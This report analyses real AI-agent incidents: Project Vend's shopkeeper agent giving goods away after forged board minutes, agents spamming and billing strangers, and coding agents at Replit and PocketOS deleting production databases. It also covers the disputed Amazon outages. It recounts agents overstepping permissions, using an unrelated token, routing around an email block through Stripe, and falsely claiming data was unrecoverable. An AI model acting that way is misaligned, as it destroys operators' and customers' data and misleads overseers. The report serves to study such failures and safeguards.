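The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, turned down requests for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the minutes and accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window, the text it works from, filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, added that the model had fewer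 guardrails than the one the public uses. Both may be right, but Claudius also had no way to check who was on the board. Agents often yield to people who are not their owners, as later experiments with OpenClaw also found.

### Models or procedures?

Anthropic says the changes that helped most included the required procedures and the research tools they relied on. It also credits better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It thinks the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped little and may have hurt, noting that this agent ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Agents that share a blind spot tend to approve each other's mistakes, as these two did with the onions.

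These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who watched the shop every day, but the experiment can't confirm them. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts in overlapping stages, and says there was no clean break between the two phases. Employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from engraved cubes. Those last two changes would have improved the results even if Claudius had stayed the same.

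Suppose the shop lost $50 a week in phase one and made $50 a week in phase two. The new model alone might have raised the result to a $40 profit, with the procedures adding the last $10. Or the procedures might have produced a $40 profit with the old model. Or neither might have worked alone, if the old model ignored procedures and the new one had no cost records to consult. The project observed only the old model with the old set-up and the new models with the new one, so its results are consistent with all three explanations.

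A cleaner comparison would also run the old model with the new procedures and the new model without them. Each combination would need several shops, because one shop might do well by luck, and every shop should face the same customers using the same tricks. Also testing the records and the chief executive separately would take 16 combinations, or 80 shops at five per combination, which is impractical in an office but feasible in a simulation.

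Simulations provide part of the answer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, every model starts with $500 and runs the same simulated vending machine for a year, and the company averages the results of five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, Opus 4.7 with about $10,900 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with about $15,500. A better model can therefore earn much more with no change in procedures. But *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of machines where every restocking trip costs money, found that four of five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed inventory rules. For routine decisions such as when to reorder, an operator may do better to use ordinary software. Neither simulation includes customers like the 70 journalists who tried to get free snacks. In the newsroom, the better model and the extra manager together were not enough, so an operator who expects customers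 like that needs limits the agent can't override, such as a minimum price in the checkout software.

### Why little harm was done, and what that limits

Project Vend put little at risk. The first phase began with $1,000, and a person had to approve purchases in phase two. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees and journalists who knew it was an experiment, and many of them enjoyed breaking it. At worst they suffered small annoyances, as when a colleague of Stern's searched the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there. Many of the mistakes happened in a shared chat, so people could often spot them quickly. Other operators can also learn from the project because Anthropic published embarrassing details and let outside reporters write their own account.

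The same features make the results hard to apply elsewhere. Few shops have customers who will spend hours on a practical joke, so Claudius may have lost more than it would have in an ordinary office. But its customers also warned it about laws and minimum wages, and a stranger who stood to profit from the onion contract might have kept quiet. The budget was also too small to show how the agents would have behaved with enough money to do serious damage.

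### Agent-run businesses in 2026

Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses, and in April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, where an agent called Luna had $100,000 to spend. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), quoting SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, reports that the balance had fallen to $60,000 by September. Rent of $7,500 a month would come to $37,500 over five months, so even a good manager might have struggled. But the SFGate reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny afternoon, and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

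People still do much of the managing at Andon Market. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it's "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI works through a checklist, and admitted to ignoring some of Luna's requests. The clerk also called Luna a decent manager who is flexible about time off. In August Luna fired another employee for lateness, leaving work and charging snacks to the shop's card. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers. Workers need these protections because a mistaken dismissal costs someone their income, whereas Claudius's worst mistakes mainly lost Anthropic some stock.

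Willison quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. Two weeks after the opening, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the café as a success. By September, technews reports, both the café and the shop were losing money, partly because of rent and wages, though Andon Labs expects them to become profitable as models improve.

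Another company, Bottleneck Labs, showed what can happen without Project Vend's protections. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. The company then gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer, working email and the instruction to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours and had no customers. After email providers blocked further messages from an agent running on Qwen 3.8, it used the payment service Stripe, which emails invoices itself, to bill strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The company stopped that agent and cancelled the invoices once recipients complained about spam, so it was in effect relying on them to monitor the agent. The seven agents spent about $360 in real transactions, while running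 the models cost around $2,800.

Andon Labs set stricter rules in its next trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents started 15 online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, had to offer easy refunds and could not contact strangers to find customers. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, before the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business and twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms.

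GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Its predecessor leads the simulated Vending-Bench 2, so success there does not guarantee sales in a real market. When every business loses money, a ranking by profit rewards an agent for doing very little. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. The trial gave each model only five businesses and lasted just over three days shortly before Christmas, so it is too small to settle which model would run a shop best.

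## Replit and PocketOS: agents that deleted live databases

The agent in Project Vend could lose only the stock and cash that Anthropic had given it. Coding agents can often reach a business's database of customers and orders, which is worth much more. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted one of these databases. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted another, belonging to a small software company called PocketOS. Both operators got their data back, but only because the companies hosting the databases had kept copies that the operators did not know about.

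### Nine days with Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent, which writes the code and runs it on Replit's servers. People call this vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, tried Replit in July 2025. He was building an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies, and posted about the trial on social media as he worked.

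Problems appeared well before the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". At the end of the eighth day, he was still fairly positive because the agent was good at discussing ideas and wrote well.

Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze". A code freeze is a period when nobody may change a program, and a software team can enforce one by locking the system that publishes changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, and the agent went on changing code. According to SaaStr's account of the incident, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

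On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without authorization, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, then ran destructive commands. Lemkin had assumed that development work used a separate database, but Replit used a single one for both testing and live data, so any mistake the agent made while testing could destroy real records.

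### False statements about the damage

When Lemkin asked whether the data could be restored, the agent answered that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit had no way to roll this back. Both claims were false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, and SaaStr writes that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

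SaaStr also suggests that the agent likely had no reliable basis for its confident answer because it couldn't access Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin could have learned more by reading the guide or asking Replit's staff.

SFist (2025) describes the agent as fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. But Lemkin was complaining about fake data before discovering the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication probably had nothing to do with hiding it. The agent may have filled gaps in the app with made-up records, much as the agents at AI Village made up testimonials.

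### What Replit changed

In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He added that Replit had backups that could restore a whole project with one click. According to SaaStr, Masad announced changes within 72 hours.

The most important change gave each app separate development and production databases and limited the agent to the development one by default. Replit also promised to move existing apps to this setup automatically. If Lemkin's agent had run the same commands with this setup, it would have destroyed test records and the community's data would have survived. This is a good fix because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user knows nothing about databases. But the limit is only a default, and a user who connects the agent to the production database loses the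 protection.

Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, extended its restore points and added a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode was a real code freeze, and considered the lack of one a problem on every vibe-coding platform. Lemkin kept using Replit, citing "mega improvements", according to SFist.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

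PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a development copy set up to resemble the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, a password or key that did not fit the system it was for). The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

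To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, not knowing that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the nine-second deletion erased them too.

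Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Masad had written something similar nine months earlier.

On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system still charged some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed. The harm reached renters who had no reason to know that a coding agent was involved.

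### Whose credential it was and what came back

Retellings of the incident differ on whose credential the agent used and how much data PocketOS recovered, but statements from the founder, Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, settle both points. The agent used a Railway token, according to both Crane and Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Cursor supplied the editor and Anthropic the model, but neither company issued the token.

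Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. According to Crane, every Railway token gave full control because none could be restricted to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, and project tokens can be limited to one environment, so Crane's claim was too broad. But Abdelwahab concedes that PocketOS's token had maximum access and that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

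All three kinds of token restrict where a program can act, but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains presumably has to work in production, and it might still be able to delete a volume there. Crane was therefore reasonable to demand tokens restricted to particular operations. Railway offers finer permissions through a separate login system, but it designed that system for outside apps.

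PocketOS got all its data back. The post gives the impression that three months of bookings were gone for good because Crane wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of fire, hardware failure and similar disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. PocketOS could not restore those copies itself and had to wait days for Railway to do it.

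Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, so that users could change their minds. The API, which programs use, had no such delay. Railway has since added one, which would have turned Crane's lost weekend into a minor annoyance. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deleted a little-used volume on Friday evening and nobody missed it until Monday morning, the volume would already be gone.

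Railway also wants agents to connect through a server it built for them, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

### The same command under three safeguards

Suppose an agent working on the staging copy of a rental company's booking system sends a request at 3 p.m. to delete the production volume. The figures below are invented.

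In the first set-up, the agent has a token that works everywhere, and the only safeguard is a prompt rule, "Never delete anything without asking." Without the rule, the agent would send a deletion request without asking in one task out of 10,000. The rule reduces this to one in 100,000. At 50 tasks a day, the operator can expect a deletion about every five and a half years instead of every 200 days. But when the rule does fail, nothing else prevents the deletion, and the company loses the whole database.

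In the second set-up, the agent's token works only in staging. The agent sends the same request, but the hosting company's server checks the token and returns an error because the volume belongs to production. No data is lost, whatever the prompt said. However, the agent then reads the error and continues with its task. At PocketOS, the agent looked for another token after a credential problem blocked it. A restricted token therefore protects the data only if the agent can't find one with broader access.

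In the third set-up, the token works everywhere and the deletion succeeds, but a separate system copies the database every night at 2 a.m. to another hosting company, for which the agent has no password. The operator restores the copy and is missing only the bookings made since 2 a.m. If the business takes 40 bookings a day, staff have to reconstruct at most 40, compared with about 3,600 if the backup were three months old.

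An operator should have both a restricted token, to prevent the loss, and a backup, to limit it and to cover mistakes that the token permits, including mistakes by people. But a backup kept for one kind of loss may not help with another. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had lost data through a command run inside a live database asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received. A reply explained that the cases were very different, because Railway keeps its snapshots for events such as the deletion of a whole volume. The new 48-hour delay would not help that customer either, since the volume was still there.

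### What PocketOS could have learned from Replit

PocketOS had a development copy separate from the live system, a safeguard Lemkin lacked. The separation did not protect PocketOS because the token let an agent working in staging delete a volume in production. PocketOS was missing a restricted credential and a recent backup outside Railway. Lemkin turned out not to need a separate backup because Replit's rollback worked.

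The clearest lesson from Replit was that a prompt rule does not stop a destructive command, even when the operator repeats it eleven times in capitals. PocketOS also relied on written rules, apparently including "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" Crane later wrote that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be in the software that carries out the action. Crane was right, but anyone who had followed Lemkin's experience could have reached the same conclusion nine months earlier. SaaStr had even published advice to keep agents away from production unless a person grants temporary access, and to verify backups independently.

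Rehearsing a recovery would have helped both operators. Replit's guide described the rollback that Lemkin was told did not exist, and Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but few people read that far in a manual. If Crane's team had once deleted a test volume and tried to rebuild the database, they would have discovered the problem with the backups in an afternoon.

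A more recent warning came seven weeks before the PocketOS incident, when *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) passed on a headline about the loss of two and a half years of records. An operator who saw it had good reason to ask where their own snapshots were stored.

Crane does not deserve all the blame. Railway had issued a token that could do far more than its purpose required, and has admitted that its process encouraged this. Crane also criticizes Cursor, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear why these guardrails did not work. They may have failed because the agent used curl, an ordinary program for sending web requests, which a filter that looks for dangerous commands by name might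 not have flagged. Railway's server was better placed to stop the deletion, because it had to interpret the request to carry it out.

Crane was using what was then Anthropic's flagship model and anticipated the objection that a better model would have prevented the accident. A better model may well make such mistakes less often, but PocketOS had set up its systems so that a single mistake could delete the live database.

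### Why a confession is not evidence of the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer in full. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and the headline calls it a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, however, advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

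When someone asks an agent to explain itself, the harness adds the question to the session text and runs the model again. The model produces an answer that fits this text, which by then contains the rules, the command, the result and the upset user's messages. It has no record of the computation that produced the command, so it cannot look up the cause. Another model that had never had access to PocketOS's systems could read the same session and write an equally fluent apology. The wording of the question also affects the answer. If Crane had asked how Railway's design had misled the agent, the reply would probably have emphasized Railway more.

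Only some of the statements in an explanation like this can be checked. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before running the command, and a log of its tool calls would confirm or refute that. It also wrote that it had guessed. That may be a reasonable description, but no log could show that the model held a particular belief about staging volumes at that moment. The same is true of the "panic" at Replit. If the harness saved any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the command, that text is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, though it may be incomplete too.

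The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that did not literally cover what it had done. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, though the agent reasoned that it was far worse, and most people would agree that the spirit of the rule covered it. The rule's wording suggests that the problem was that nobody had written a rule about volumes, but an operator who took the confession at face value would conclude that the agent had broken a clear rule.

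The Replit case shows the risk of trusting an agent's account of its own mistake. The agent truthfully admitted deleting the data but falsely said it could not be recovered. Lemkin already had reason to be wary. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in the trial, Lemkin had asked the agent to write an apology email and thought the result contained lies or half-truths.

Agents can still help to find a cause if they work from records. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's reply to someone after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on their Mac. Claude had read the user's log and pointed to a command that deleted three project folders and "~/", shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the command can check this without trusting Claude. But Claude's comment that the agent had included the home directory "accidentally" was an interpretation, because the log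 shows only the command.

### Deletions by newer models

The best-documented later case involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. Most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to their computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to use a temporary folder as the user's home directory, then deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", which is again a guess about a model's intentions. The sequence of steps is more useful, because users can work out from it which settings to change.

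Later that month a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. The details come from Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent was using Prisma, a tool that compares database designs with the help of a scratch database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. Much of the content was recoverable from backups and other sources. The mechanism is plausible and specific, but the story depends on one person's post.

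The same is true of the loss of 48,000 files in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces it to a single Reddit post, since deleted, by a developer who had been using Claude Code. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with about 7,300 files it was meant to delete. It also deleted the versions stored in the local git history, so the developer could not use them to recover the files. Ten similar jobs had gone well before this one, which probably made it seem safe.

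An even weaker report concerns a newer model. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on Codex's GitHub page, lasertiger describes more than $10,000 in damage by an agent running on GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 is enough to establish that agents were still deleting the wrong things in mid-2026. None of these cases shows how often this happens, which would take a count across many incidents.

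The most widely reported case of the autumn was probably not an agent failure. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about AI being involved, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's own investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named official stood behind its version, while Aftonbladet's sources remained anonymous. TV4 also blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

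## Amazon: outages and the dispute over their cause

Unlike PocketOS, a small company whose staff did not know what their own token could do, Amazon runs some of the world's largest computer systems and has had a formal process for learning from outages for more than two decades. Even so, one of its live services went down in December 2025, and its shopping site failed several times in one week in March 2026. News reports linked the failures in both months to AI tools, while Amazon blamed user error. The dispute matters to other operators because the two explanations call for different precautions.

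### The December interruption

Both sides agree that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had an outage in one of its two mainland China regions in December 2025. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. It calls the event "extremely limited" because computing, storage and databases kept working and no customer asked about the interruption.

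The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report in which four unnamed people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Cloud engineers often describe one in a template that software can use to build it. If a broken environment is hard to repair, deleting it and building a new one can be quicker. In production, though, customers have no service until the new environment works. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's tool for such templates, but does not name a source.

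Some retellings overstate Amazon's denial. Wondrasek (2026) writes in *Amazon's Internal Probe* that Amazon denied Kiro's direct involvement. But Amazon told the Financial Times it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", conceding that they were.

Amazon also disputes which division a second incident affected, but has acknowledged that the incident happened. The Financial Times had reported another disruption, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote on its blog that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

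Neither side is neutral. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells these agents to its cloud customers, so a story about an AI-caused outage is bad for its business. The newspaper's sources may have had grievances, since Amazon was cutting jobs and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, which would probably settle most of the disagreement.

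### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest, on 5 March, lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment.

NDTV relays figures that Business Insider found in internal documents. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the 5 March outage, which followed a change put into production without the formal documentation and approval process. It lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, when customers saw the wrong delivery times. Amazon's assistant Q was partly responsible for the 2 March outage. If the figures are right, Amazon lost about one-fiftieth as many orders in the outage with a reported link to AI as in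 the one without.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one error spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. The contributing factors it listed included new use of generative AI for which best practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established".

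According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. Whoever removed the reference may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a draft that overstated the role of AI. Nobody has said publicly who made the edit or why, so it is weak evidence for either view. The admission about safeguards is stronger evidence because a senior manager was telling the company's own engineers something unflattering.

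Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not give a date for the incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, the only one the documents connect to an AI tool. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims and that AWS was not involved in the outages.

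The OECD's database of AI incidents now presents the disputed version as fact. A language model wrote the entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, which states that AI-assisted code changes brought down both Amazon's online store and AWS services. Anyone who counts AI accidents from such a database would include several outages that Amazon says had nothing to do with AI.

### Whether senior sign-off became mandatory

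The Financial Times reports that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Business Insider's documents describe a different rule. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review every change to any of about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that can directly affect shoppers. The rule applied whether or not an engineer used AI, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied adding a requirement for people who use AI. The rule does not explain the sentence about senior engineers, which may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a practice that some teams already had. The extra review of critical systems is therefore well supported, but Amazon denies the reported special rule for AI-assisted changes.

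At least one Amazon retail team does have a strict rule for AI. Steve Tarcza, who leads a group that builds tools for Amazon's retail developers, described it in an April 2026 interview, published as Anderson's *AWS keynote hypes AI as magic*. Wondrasek quotes Tarcza as saying that "every mutating step that an AI might do requires a human to approve it". This covers any step that changes something, even publishing a document. Tarcza's team also leaves deployments to conventional software. These rules may be older than the March outages, in which case they don't contradict Amazon's denial.

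### Testing "user error, not AI"

Amazon argues that the December failure could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is right about permissions, because a role that allows the deletion of a production environment allows it whether an engineer, an old script or Kiro is using the role. Large outages also happen without language models. According to Engadget, a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

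An engineer who knew that customers were using Cost Explorer could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have tried a smaller repair first or built the new environment before removing the old one. It is hard to be sure, because Amazon has not explained what Kiro was supposed to fix, and engineers sometimes delete the wrong thing too. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts to check this against.

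Both sides could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company makes 1,000 repairs a month using a role that is too broad. If people delete a production environment in one repair out of 10,000, the company can expect an accident about every ten months. If agents do it in one out of 1,000, it can expect one every month. A narrower role would prevent the accidents in both cases, while a better model might only bring the agents down to the human rate. The company may also have tolerated the broad role for years because accidents were rare, and then find that it has become dangerous although nobody changed it.

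Amazon's explanation also doesn't account for why Kiro's approval step failed to prevent the deletion. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The broad permissions explain only why AWS's servers accepted the deletion. Either someone had turned off the approval step for this kind of action, or Kiro requested authorization and someone granted it.

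If an engineer read a request to delete the production environment and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had let Kiro act without asking for approval, the mistake was giving it that much freedom, and Kiro's choice to delete the environment was a direct cause of the outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second explanation. A log of the approval requests would show which is correct.

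### What an agent inherits from an engineer

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. This avoids the need to set up a separate account for the agent, but it gives the agent more access than the task requires.

An engineer's role might permit 200 kinds of operation, of which the engineer uses 15 in a normal week. The other 185 do little harm while the engineer has no reason to use them. An agent with the same role can use all 200, and when the obvious repair fails, it may try one the engineer would never have considered. The agent at PocketOS did something similar with a token meant for web domains.

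The agent can also inherit an engineer's exemptions from review. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, according to the Financial Times, but the engineers in both incidents did not need that approval. A company may reasonably exempt an experienced engineer who has to fix urgent problems at night, but it bases that exemption on the engineer's record, and the agent has no such record.

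If the agent has no identity of its own, its requests also reach the server under the engineer's role. An investigator may then need the agent's session log as well as the server's log to tell whether the engineer or the agent chose an action. The agent also lacks much of what makes the engineer's broad access tolerable, such as unwritten knowledge of which customers depend on a service and when they use it.

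The remedy is to give the agent its own role, with fewer permissions than the engineer has. AWS now sells an MCP Server that lets agents use more than 15,000 AWS operations and allows a company to set different limits for people and agents. The newsletter Last Week in AWS praised this feature amid general alarm about the product. A company still has to decide what those limits should be.

### One accident, several remedies

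An operator who attributes the December outage to user error will correct the role and train staff. One who attributes it to the agent will require approval for deletions or keep agents away from production repairs. Both address a real problem, because the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. Correcting the role and training staff would still let an agent make bad choices within its correct permissions, while restricting only the agent would leave the broad role available to a careless person or script.

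Amazon's response was better than its slogan. It introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person can catch a bad deletion whether an engineer or an agent proposed it. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The second omission matters more, because if an engineer gets approval to enter production and then starts an agent there, the reviewer has approved the access without seeing what the agent will do.

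The wiki incident raises the same problem in a milder form. Amazon wrote that its cause was "unrelated to AI", and an engineer could have read the outdated page without an AI tool. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date, or that it mentions a system the company has since replaced. An AI tool can turn the same page into a fluent answer that leaves out both clues. Telling engineers to verify the tool's advice would help, and so would having the tool display the source and age of its information. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. It also admitted that its systems had let the error "have broader impact than it should have", so limiting how far one mistake can spread would have helped regardless of who or what was to blame.

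Quinn, who writes about AWS for a living, objects that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks to defend its AI and blamed its engineers in both. Quinn cannot recall Amazon publishing such rebuttals for an ordinary outage. Amazon had good reason to correct the claim about AI-written code, but "user error" poorly describes an accident in which the company had issued a role that was too broad and had let engineers skip a second approval. Those are decisions about how AWS runs its systems, and an individual engineer may have had no say in them.

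### Controlled friction and its price

Treadwell called the March measures "controlled friction", meaning that they deliberately slowed changes where a mistake would do the most damage. According to NDTV, engineers working on the 335 critical systems had to get two reviews, record each change in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, some "deterministic" and some "agentic". A deterministic safeguard is ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, such as a check that rejects any change without two approvals, while an agentic one uses AI to examine the change.

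The deterministic part matters because Amazon already had rules that people did not follow. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that some failures were traced to a missing or bypassed requirement that two people authorise code changes. The 5 March outage, the most expensive of the week, also followed a change that skipped the approval process. As with a prompt rule, stricter wording would not have helped, but software that blocks any deployment without the approvals could have.

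Reviewing changes takes a lot of engineers' time. If a team makes 40 changes a week and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every change, review takes 40 hours, about one engineer's full working week. If AI tools double the number of changes to 80, review takes 80 hours, using up part of the time the tools saved. Changes also have to wait until both reviewers are free, which is a nuisance for a new feature and potentially serious for an urgent repair. Applying the rule only to critical systems reduces the work and delays, but leaves other systems with whatever protection they had before.

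Amazon may also be short of reviewers, and overloaded reviewers may approve changes without reading them properly. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn compares the peer-review rule to firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning. The Financial Times had earlier reported engineers' complaints that job cuts left them with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Tarcza warned that companies must keep hiring junior engineers, or eventually nobody will be left to maintain the systems.

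To speed up review, Tarcza's team has the AI first write a specification, a description of what the code should do, which a person checks before the AI writes any code. A misunderstanding is easier to correct at that stage than after it has spread through hundreds of lines. But Tarcza conceded that this only reduces errors and that the AI sometimes goes beyond the specification.

### Later evidence

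The 90 days should have ended in June 2026, but no public figures show whether outages became rarer. That month Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS, told Fortune (2026) that without proper guardrails for agents in production "we may be flying blind". He was speaking about deployments in general, so the remark is not evidence of how Amazon's own safeguards performed.
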